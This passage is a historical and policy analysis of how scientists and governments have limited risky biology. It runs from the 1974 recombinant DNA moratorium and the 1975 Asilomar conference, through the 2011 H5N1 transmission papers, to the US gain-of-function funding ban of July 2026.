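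Berg's decision bound nobody else. Over the next two years other biologists learned to use an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way, which made splicing far easier. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes between bacteria. Other laboratories soon wrote to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. This is the pattern behind the unilateralist's curse, because the experiment was about to happen even though one scientist had held back.

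An attempt to control the materials had also gone badly. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. James Watson, then director at Cold Spring Harbor, responded by listing the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. The NIH eventually backed Lewis and made outside researchers sign an agreement, but Fredrickson notes that some didn't keep to it.

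In June 1973 Boyer described the new splicing method at a conference in New Hampshire. Two scientists there were alarmed enough to ask for a discussion, and the participants voted to have the US National Academy of Sciences look into the hazards. The Academy gave the task to Berg.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg and ten other biologists published their answer in *Science* as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment until researchers understood the hazards better or had a way to stop the new molecules spreading:

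- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria don't already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium or another virus

They asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacterial DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

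The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. Several of them, including Cohen and Boyer, were giving up their own work. Cohen had not been in the original group. According to one account that Fredrickson cites, he threatened to publish a rival letter when he found that the group included no plasmid experts, and Berg then invited him to sign.

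Many scientists disliked the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished the authors had been less pompous, and was angrier still because one printed version left out a word and so appeared to ban his long-standing research. Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist, stopped the relevant experiments in his own laboratory and circulated 16 pages arguing that some restrictions should be tighter. Despite the objections, Berg and Singer (1995) state in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was universally observed.

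### What the conference decided

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, attended the conference in February 1975. Berg chose the guest list. Sixteen journalists also attended, on the condition that they file no stories until the conference ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. When one working group presented a strict and detailed scheme, Anderson asked how many of its members had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the proposed restrictions, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and which government agencies might step in. Fredrickson thinks this did a lot to unite the participants.

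The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, then opposed the full provisional statement. Cohen objected that he hadn't seen the final wording.

Berg, Singer and three other organisers wrote up the conference's conclusions in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). They proposed four levels of containment, and their main principle was that an experiment's containment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible.

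| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary good practice: laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that, on the evidence, won't make an organism noticeably more harmful | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for procedures that create airborne droplets |
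| Moderate | Some probability of a significant risk of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm to laboratory staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air, and rigorously tested weakened organisms |

The precautions combined physical and biological barriers. Physical barriers, such as cabinets and air locks, keep an organism in the room. Biological barriers make an escape less dangerous, because scientists splice DNA into bacteria and viruses that can't survive or spread in nature. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for biological barriers at the conference, and the organisers thought they could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Participants agreed to share the weakened strains freely as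 they developed them.

They also agreed that experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available if they used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, or would make harmful products on a large scale.

The organisers expected many of their estimates to be wrong. They wrote that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved, and that experience might well show the hazards to be smaller than they feared. Their statement restricts what scientists do in the laboratory, the first of the five points at which a limit can act, but not what they may publish.

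### The NIH guidelines and how they loosened

The day after the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, after what its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes as an extensive scientific and public airing of the issues. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the guidelines bound only research the NIH funded. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants, and most companies chose to comply.

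The debate grew much angrier after the conference. Towns held public meetings about whether to allow the research, opponents went to court to stop it, and members of Congress introduced bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium. Two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In March 1977, a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations, he answered that it had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again.

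Meanwhile evidence was accumulating about *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that about 80% of the studies used. Anderson and a colleague had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson says that the debate there moved too fast for people to take such points in. Scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that there was no serious danger of turning the strain into an epidemic germ. Johnson lists the changes that the NIH then made:

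- December 1978: it issued a less restrictive version with a built-in procedure for further changes, and added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists.
- January 1980: it lowered the physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and many researchers no longer had to notify the NIH of the details.
- November 1980: it lowered containment requirements again.
- July 1981: it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.
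- April 1982: it kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, had co-sponsored a proposal to make them voluntary.

Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them. They think other regulators should copy this approach, because strict rules often stay in place long after people know that a risk is minimal.

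### Why the pause held

In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalls that "a very tiny number of people" did recombinant DNA work in the 1970s, which made it possible to keep under control. There were so few laboratories that the eleven people who signed the call for a pause were a good share of those who could have broken it.

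They also depended on the same funders. The NIH was a major funder of molecular biology in the United States and also supported some laboratories in Europe. In France, the government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. The pause was therefore less voluntary than is commonly thought, at least for scientists who needed further grants.

The pause also required relatively little of biologists. It covered two types of experiment, lasted about seven months, and left them plenty of other work to do. The letter announcing the pause also called for a meeting to reconsider it, so scientists who cooperated had a date to wait for and could expect their field to have a say in the rules. Lewis's conditions on his viruses had no end date and gave recipients no say in the rules, which may be partly why some recipients broke the agreement.

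Commercial interest was still weak, or at least not public. Cobb (2025), a zoologist and historian of genetics, reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key splicing technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public by the time of the conference, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

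The claim that everyone complied warrants some caution, because it comes from the people who organised the pause and nobody inspected any laboratories. The lack of inspections hardly mattered in open science, since a biologist who broke the pause could not have claimed credit for the result without revealing the breach. But the need to publish for credit was no protection against secret work, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's hidden biological weapons programme.

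### Disputes over the lessons

The conference dealt only with accidents. Charles Weiner, a historian of science quoted by GMWatch (2025), complained that it had focused "on the means, not the ends", leaving out the genetic alteration of human beings and the possible abuse of the research. Berg and Singer reply that the omission was deliberate, because the participants had only a few days and it seemed premature to debate such speculative uses. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that scientists had raised a specific question about health hazards and had to answer it first.

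That defence is reasonable for gene therapy and engineered crops, which took years to arrive, but poor for weapons. The participants assumed that the 1972 convention had dealt with biological warfare, and the NIH committee relied on the same assumption in June 1982, when it decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. The Soviet programme proved them wrong, though rules attached to American research grants would not have stopped it.

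Other critics object to who made the decision. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated an open letter during the conference arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this technology wisely by themselves. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later pointed out that the organisers could have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease and invited environmental and occupational health groups, though he conceded that they might then have lost control of the issues. Keeping control was part of the purpose, since Baltimore had described the coming meeting in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to a statement by campaign groups that GMWatch published.

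Berg argues that the conference won the public's trust because the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to lose from it, and because the press watched them argue. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that self-regulation may secure scientists' autonomy in the short run, but thinks it has ultimately bred "reactive distrust". The events of 1976 to 1978 fit Hurlbut's account better, since people went to court to stop the biologists, which they would hardly have done if they had trusted them. But Congress eventually left the matter to the NIH, which brought outsiders onto its committee.

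The hardest question is how to interpret the later safety record. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and they accepted that those who had seen no risk at all were right. A supporter can credit the precautions for this record, but a sceptic can answer, as Anderson did, that the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad" worrying about hazards that nobody knew to exist. Fredrickson would exclude the record from the argument altogether, because the participants had to decide without it.

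Containment can't explain most of the safety record, because the NIH exempted the most widely used strain from its rules in 1981 and the harm still didn't appear. Ordinary experiments were probably safe from the start, but this is less clear for the riskiest ones, some of which still needed prior review after 1982. The pause delayed two types of experiment by seven months, which was a small burden for finding out whether there was a problem. The strict containment rules that lasted until the end of the decade are harder to defend, since much of the reassuring evidence was available by 1977.

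### The return to Asilomar in 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary and discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers, led by the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, wanted a broader guest list than the original conference had. They invited social scientists, campaigners and members of indigenous groups, and a fifth of the participants were younger researchers. People also came from China and the Global South, which Cobb says were entirely absent in 1975.

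Some participants doubted that a meeting like the first could succeed now. Imperiale told Michigan Public that the tools for altering genes have become cheap, easy to use and widely available, and that the stakes are higher. He no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how science proceeds. John Marken of the California Institute of Technology pointed to microbes that people want to survive outside the lab, for example in concrete, where they could repair cracks. The barriers of 1975 were meant to prevent such survival. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who has called for a moratorium on mirror life, still thought such meetings were useful for discussing safeguards for technologies that barely exist.

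Commercial interest is the other big change. Berg wrote in 2004 that the model would work less well for newer disputes, because economic interests and ethical conflicts often complicate them and opponents are already entrenched. Cobb concluded from the 2025 meeting that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, since it is too late to do much once large financial interests are involved. He heard few if any direct criticisms of the biotechnology industry there, and noticed that participants hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although the organisers had raised it.

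Critics of the first conference also criticized the second. Inf'OGM (2025) objected that it was again a closed meeting of selected participants. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended as one of the younger invitees, subtitled her account "Move fast, don't ask questions" (*The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, 2025).

The 2025 meeting produced 27 documents called entreaties, each of which needed support from only 10% of participants. They include a condemnation of biological weapons and a proposal for graded access to biological data. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to explain why these are weaker than the 1975 statement. The scientists in 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty is a request for someone else to act, so its signers make no commitment that a regulator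 could ratify.

The comparison is fair, but a promise would have been harder to make in 2025. The participants came from many fields and had no single funder, and most of them weren't doing the work that worried them. A group that discussed releasing engineered organisms into soil and water came closest to the old approach. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes their idea of environmental safety levels, modelled on the containment levels that laboratories have used since the 1970s. Cobb recalls that during several hours of debate on how to measure such risks, someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for doing it, and was told that it didn't.

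## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: from the 2011 flu papers to the 2026 US funding ban

The Asilomar rules governed laboratory work but not publication. In 2011 two separate teams of virologists made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread between mammals, and the US government had to decide quickly whether their methods should be published. Their work is the best-known example of gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this research is uncontroversial. The dispute is about the small part that makes pathogens more dangerous, which rule-makers have struggled to define. Warmbrod writes in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* (2023) that researchers don't even share a standard definition of "gain of function".

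### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a type of influenza that mainly infects birds. By the end of 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed nearly 600 human cases over eight years, and more than half of those patients had died. People very rarely caught the virus from each other, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to find out, and the NIH helped to fund both. Each group produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a substitute for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

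The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board, a group of outside experts created in 2004, could only give advice. Warmbrod counts it among the changes that followed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. In 2007 the board had proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research, but the government had not put one in place, so no federal policy required the NIH to consider misuse before it funded the flu experiments. The viruses existed and the papers were finished before anyone asked whether the work was too dangerous.

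In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members thought a pandemic caused by such a virus could be exceptionally severe, and that the risk of helping someone start one outweighed the benefits of full publication. The board had never before asked journals to withhold part of a paper. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider the recommendation if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

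On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. In February, a small group of mostly flu specialists met at the WHO's invitation in Geneva and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

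One reason the majority gave was that they no longer thought the details would let someone misuse the research immediately. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, a point early press coverage had obscured. Members had heard evidence that knowing the relevant genetic changes could help health officials monitor wild viruses, and they worried that secrecy would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on.

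Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that leaked soon afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Whether or not he was right, the board hadn't abandoned the idea that some results should stay private. Six members still wanted to hold back one of the papers, and the others had to choose between full publication and a selective sharing scheme that nobody had managed to set up. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

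### Why leaving out the details didn't work

The board's first recommendation required someone to decide who should receive the missing details. Laboratories that monitor flu in countries where H5N1 circulates had a good claim to them, as did vaccine developers and other flu researchers, a great many people in dozens of countries. American officials spent the winter trying to design a system for vetting recipients. The Geneva group concluded that nobody could build one in time, because it was unclear who would hold the information, who would choose the recipients and how to stop them from passing it on.

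The politics of flu samples made this harder. In 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's network because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members didn't agree on new terms for sharing samples and benefits until 2011. A few months later the United States proposed that scientists in the countries that supplied the viruses apply for permission to read research on those viruses.

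Export law created another obstacle. American export controls exempt basic research if the researchers intend to publish it. Once they agree to withhold part of it, that part can lose the exemption, and emailing it to a colleague abroad may require a licence. A 1985 presidential directive also required agencies to classify any results of federally funded basic research that they needed to control, and to leave the rest unrestricted. The flu papers fit neither category, because Indonesian health officials needed to read them but the general public arguably shouldn't.

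An intention to publish could exempt research from export control in the United States, but the Dutch government treated sending the paper to *Science* as an export of sensitive technology and told Fouchier to apply for a licence. He argued that European export rules exempt basic research, but applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgement aside in 2015 without settling whether the exemption covered him.

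Redaction would also have come late. It can address what Bostrom calls a data hazard, the risk from specific details, but Fouchier had already told a conference that making such a virus was possible. Reviewers, editors, board members and colleagues had also seen the manuscripts. A scheme set up before the experiments began, with a list of approved recipients and a legal basis for sharing, might have worked considerably better. The episode is therefore weak evidence against selective publication in general, but much stronger evidence against improvising it after researchers have submitted their papers.

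### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The flu researchers extended their pause several times and ended it in January 2013. The pause held for much the same reasons as the one in 1974: few laboratories could do the work, and many of them relied on the NIH. Meanwhile, the government had begun writing rules that would apply before an experiment rather than after it. In March 2012 it told agencies to review their own grants for certain dangerous kinds of experiment. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents that followed in February 2013.

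Laboratory accidents brought the subject back in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* defines the scope as work that increases a virus's ability to cause disease or to spread among mammals by respiratory droplets.

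The announcement surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, called it "really excellent news". He appears at each later stage of this history. Because he wants strict rules, his doubts about particular ones deserve more weight than doubts from people who oppose regulation in general.

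The funding pause lasted three years. The advisory board studied the risks and benefits and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the health department ended the pause and began sending that subset to an internal committee. The committee met in private, and the department didn't publish its members' names. In early 2019 *Science* revealed that the committee had approved new flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. The government had not announced the approvals. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years because it saw only those that funding agencies chose to refer.

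| Date | What the rule covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | Each funding agency reviewed its own grants |
| October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals | The White House stopped new funding, and the NIH granted exemptions |
| December 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely in people and cause severe disease | A health department committee, if the funding agency referred the project |
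| May 2024 | A longer list of agents, and any pathogen that an experiment might give greater pandemic potential | Universities identified the projects, and funding agencies reviewed them |
| May 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin, if the work could make it more dangerous in one of seven ways | Funding agencies suspended the work until a new policy was ready |
| July 2026 | Any biological agent, with the same seven outcomes | Nobody may fund the work with federal money, and a new board reviews borderline cases |

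The Covid pandemic turned a dispute among specialists into a national one. The NIH had funded scientists in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, who altered bat coronaviruses. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid, and scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or in a laboratory. But the NIH had not sent the project to the review committee, and critics took that as proof that an agency shouldn't judge its own grants.

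The White House responded in May 2024 with new rules for risky pathogen research. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), reproduced from *Science*, explains that more studies would need special review than before, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that attempts to recreate extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for being clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the riskiest projects.

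The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) promised the replacement within 120 days, by early September, and told researchers to pause "dangerous gain-of-function research" until then. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

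The delay mattered because the temporary rule was so broad. In a formal notice in June 2025, NIH (2025) told researchers that it would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and suspend the rest. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the grants that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged harmless. According to the agency's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them that they shouldn't have made that judgement and had the full list paused. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for HIV and tuberculosis research, counted more than 40 suspended awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. In a letter, Memoli flagged 172 more for possible suspension.

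### What the July 2026 policy bars

The United States Government (2026) called the result its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It forbids federal funding for research with a biological agent that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". In plainer words, the outcomes are:

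- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting useful immune responses to it, or making vaccines against it less effective
- making it resistant to useful drugs and other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

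A footnote to the first outcome adds mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Purely computational work stays legal and fundable in most cases.

Earlier American rules relied largely on lists of pathogens, or on whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic. The new rule has neither limit. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things, spoil food, or damage materials. Significant consequences could include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or trade losses for an important crop.

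Researchers must attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and their universities must certify the answer. If it might, the university needs a committee of at least five life scientists to analyse the project's risks and benefits. The proposal then goes to a new review board that serves the entire federal government and should normally answer within 90 days. The government must publish the names of the board's members, who come from fields that include microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The board can send scientists back to change an experiment so that it no longer meets the definition, but it cannot approve one that does. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rule didn't apply to them.

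Scientists who realise during an experiment that it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the rules are broken, the laboratory or its university can lose its current federal grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Universities must also accept that compliance is a condition of payment, so they can be sued for defrauding the government if they falsely certify that they comply.

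These restrictions apply through federal funding, so a company that takes none can continue the research. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would need new legislation, and a group of agencies is to explore the options. For now, universities with federal life sciences funding must report privately funded projects of this kind every year. The government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without such funding to adopt similar checks, though it warned that refusing might count against them if they later applied for federal money. Members of Congress have introduced bills to ban federal funding by statute or create an independent reviewer, but these also deal with federally funded work. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, from the Congressional Research Service, lists both approaches among the options.

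The ban binds every federal funder and also covers federally funded research abroad. No federal money may go to life sciences research in countries that the government classes as a concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, gives China as the main example. But the US government can only encourage other governments to stop funding the banned experiments, and one of the two groups behind the flu papers works outside the US.

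Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance, which meant 18 October and 17 November 2026, counting from 20 July. Huxiu gives 26 October for the board, which fits a count from the public announcement on 28 July. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, since its introduction allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, was covering reactions to new guidance in late September, so some of it was evidently circulating by then. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline in full. The deadlines matter to the suspended scientists because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps their projects paused until both the guidance and the board exist.

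### Too loose, too strict, or both

The government first argues that some experiments are never worth their risks. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, also wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the policy as replacing several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard" that will restore public trust.

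The argument that a funder shouldn't judge the risks of its own research is a good one. The NIH paid for the 2011 flu experiments, later had to help decide what to do about them, and controlled which projects the 2017 committee saw. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, urged the health department to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks. A board with named members and annual public reports partly meets that recommendation, and partly provides what Lipsitch had found lacking in the 2024 policy.

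The claim to have produced a clear standard is much less convincing. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which excerpts the *Science* report, Lipsitch says that the ways agencies could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Almost any experiment on how a germ infects its host could alter one of the seven properties, so in practice most cases depend on the condition about societal consequences, which uses terms such as "substantially negative". A strict official could count a modest agricultural loss, while the definitions allow a lenient one to accept a researcher's assurance that harm was possible but highly unlikely. Another footnote calls for weighing the benefits for new medicines against the harm, although the policy's opening paragraph describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance".

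Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is deliberately vague. She told *Science* that it was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Huxiu also reports her more practical objection that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. This objection is especially strong against the penalties, because a researcher can lose funding for failing to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous gain-of-function research. The safest course is therefore to avoid any experiment whose result might qualify. It is hard to establish whether anyone intended this, but the penalty gives researchers the same reason for caution either way.

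The American Society for Microbiology, the main professional body in the field, says it supports strong oversight. But ASM (2026) warned that the policy's categories are so broad that shutting the research down would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre that Osterholm founded at the University of Minnesota, that the government should pay for better facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. He did welcome one part of the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American safety standards (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

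Segal's alternative is reasonable for ordinary pathogen research but a poor answer to the experiments that started the dispute. Better training makes an accident less likely, but it wouldn't make a resulting pandemic any smaller. It also does nothing to stop someone else from using the published results. The society has an interest in the outcome too, because its members do the research. But Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter control for more than a decade, and Gronvall share the worry that uncertainty will discourage studies with very little risk. Lipsitch supported the new order only cautiously when it appeared in 2025, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

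The 40 suspended projects are the best evidence so far of how officials apply the wording. About half concern tuberculosis. Huxiu reports that this puzzled scientists, because the disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. But drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes, and it is also one of the biggest problems in treating tuberculosis. Other suspended projects study the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using a pathogen directly. These cases suggest that, in the short run, officials have restricted too much research. The new board could correct this, since screening out harmless projects is part of its job, but the 2025 suspensions show what happens when officials aren't allowed to make such judgements.

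The policy still sets up no system for sharing withheld details with people abroad who need them, and the lack of one defeated the 2011 recommendation. It only asks researchers to plan how they will manage sensitive information and suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts that describe borderline work. The new rules make a paper like Fouchier's less likely, at least with American money. If a privately funded laboratory submitted one anyway, the journal's editors would face much the same choice as in 2011.

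### What the experiments were worth, and what the limits cost

Supporters of the flu experiments said from the start that the research would help people prepare for a pandemic. Anthony Fauci, Francis Collins and Gary Nabel, all senior NIH officials, argued in *The Washington Post* in December 2011 that knowing how a virus might adapt to mammals would tell health officials what to look for in nature. According to CenterWatch, when the NIH announced the pause in 2014, it still defended such studies as a way to assess the pandemic potential of new viruses.

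The CDC drew on both groups' experiments, along with many others, for its 2012 inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 that might signal a greater danger to people. The agency also scores new flu viruses by their likely threat, based partly on genetic signs of adaptation to mammals, and those scores influence which viruses governments choose when they prepare vaccines in advance. The 2011 work also answered its original question, because virologists could no longer assume that H5N1 was unable to spread between mammals. GAO also credits research of this kind with advancing scientific knowledge.

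The practical benefit is harder to establish. The same genetic change can have different effects in different strains, and a virus may adapt by a route that nobody has tried in a laboratory, so a list of warning signs can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. Such a list also helps only if someone collects and analyzes samples promptly. H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024. Better knowledge of mutations would not have shortened that delay, because nobody was testing cows for flu. Vaccine makers can prepare a vaccine from a virus that circulates in nature, and don't need one that scientists have made more transmissible. Flu surveillance and vaccines therefore don't depend on these experiments, though both have probably benefited a little.

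Against that stands a small chance of a very large disaster, and the two sides have produced estimates that are almost comically far apart. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, took from American records a rate of about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They assumed that an infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives

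0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01% and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.1%

as the range for the chance of causing a pandemic in one year of work at one laboratory. Because flu can reach so many people, they put the average toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each such year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that figures for average laboratories didn't apply to his, where staff were vaccinated and worked behind several extra barriers. He calculated that an infection there which spread to others should happen less than once in 33 billion years. He reached that figure by combining the reductions in risk from each safeguard, which works only if a single mistake doesn't defeat several at once, and in real accidents one often does. The CDC's contaminated flu sample came from a specialist laboratory whose staff were also supposed to have several layers of protection. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, on the other hand,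 depends on a virus staying extremely deadly while spreading like ordinary flu, which is far from certain. Even if their lower figure is ten times too high, it still implies an average of 200 deaths a year for each laboratory, and a funder would need to expect large benefits from the research to justify that.

The harm done by the limits has depended mainly on how many other experiments they also restricted. The researchers' voluntary 2012 pause delayed one line of flu research by about a year. The 2014 pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. Several of those ten aimed to develop a way of studying MERS in mice, which scientists needed for testing treatments and vaccines. Adapting a virus to mice can fall under a rule about making viruses more harmful to mammals, even though it may not make the virus more dangerous to people. The mistake of stopping these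 projects was fairly easy to correct, because the pause covered three named diseases and the NIH could examine each project.

The 2025 suspensions have lasted more than a year and have affected work that has little to do with pandemics. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, more than any other single infection. According to Treatment Action Group, the suspended projects included a wide range of basic studies of the bacterium. Nobody can measure the value of such research in advance, so any figure for lost treatments would be a guess. In a joint letter in July 2025, ASM and other organisations argued that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease, and that the projects had already been through a high level of review.

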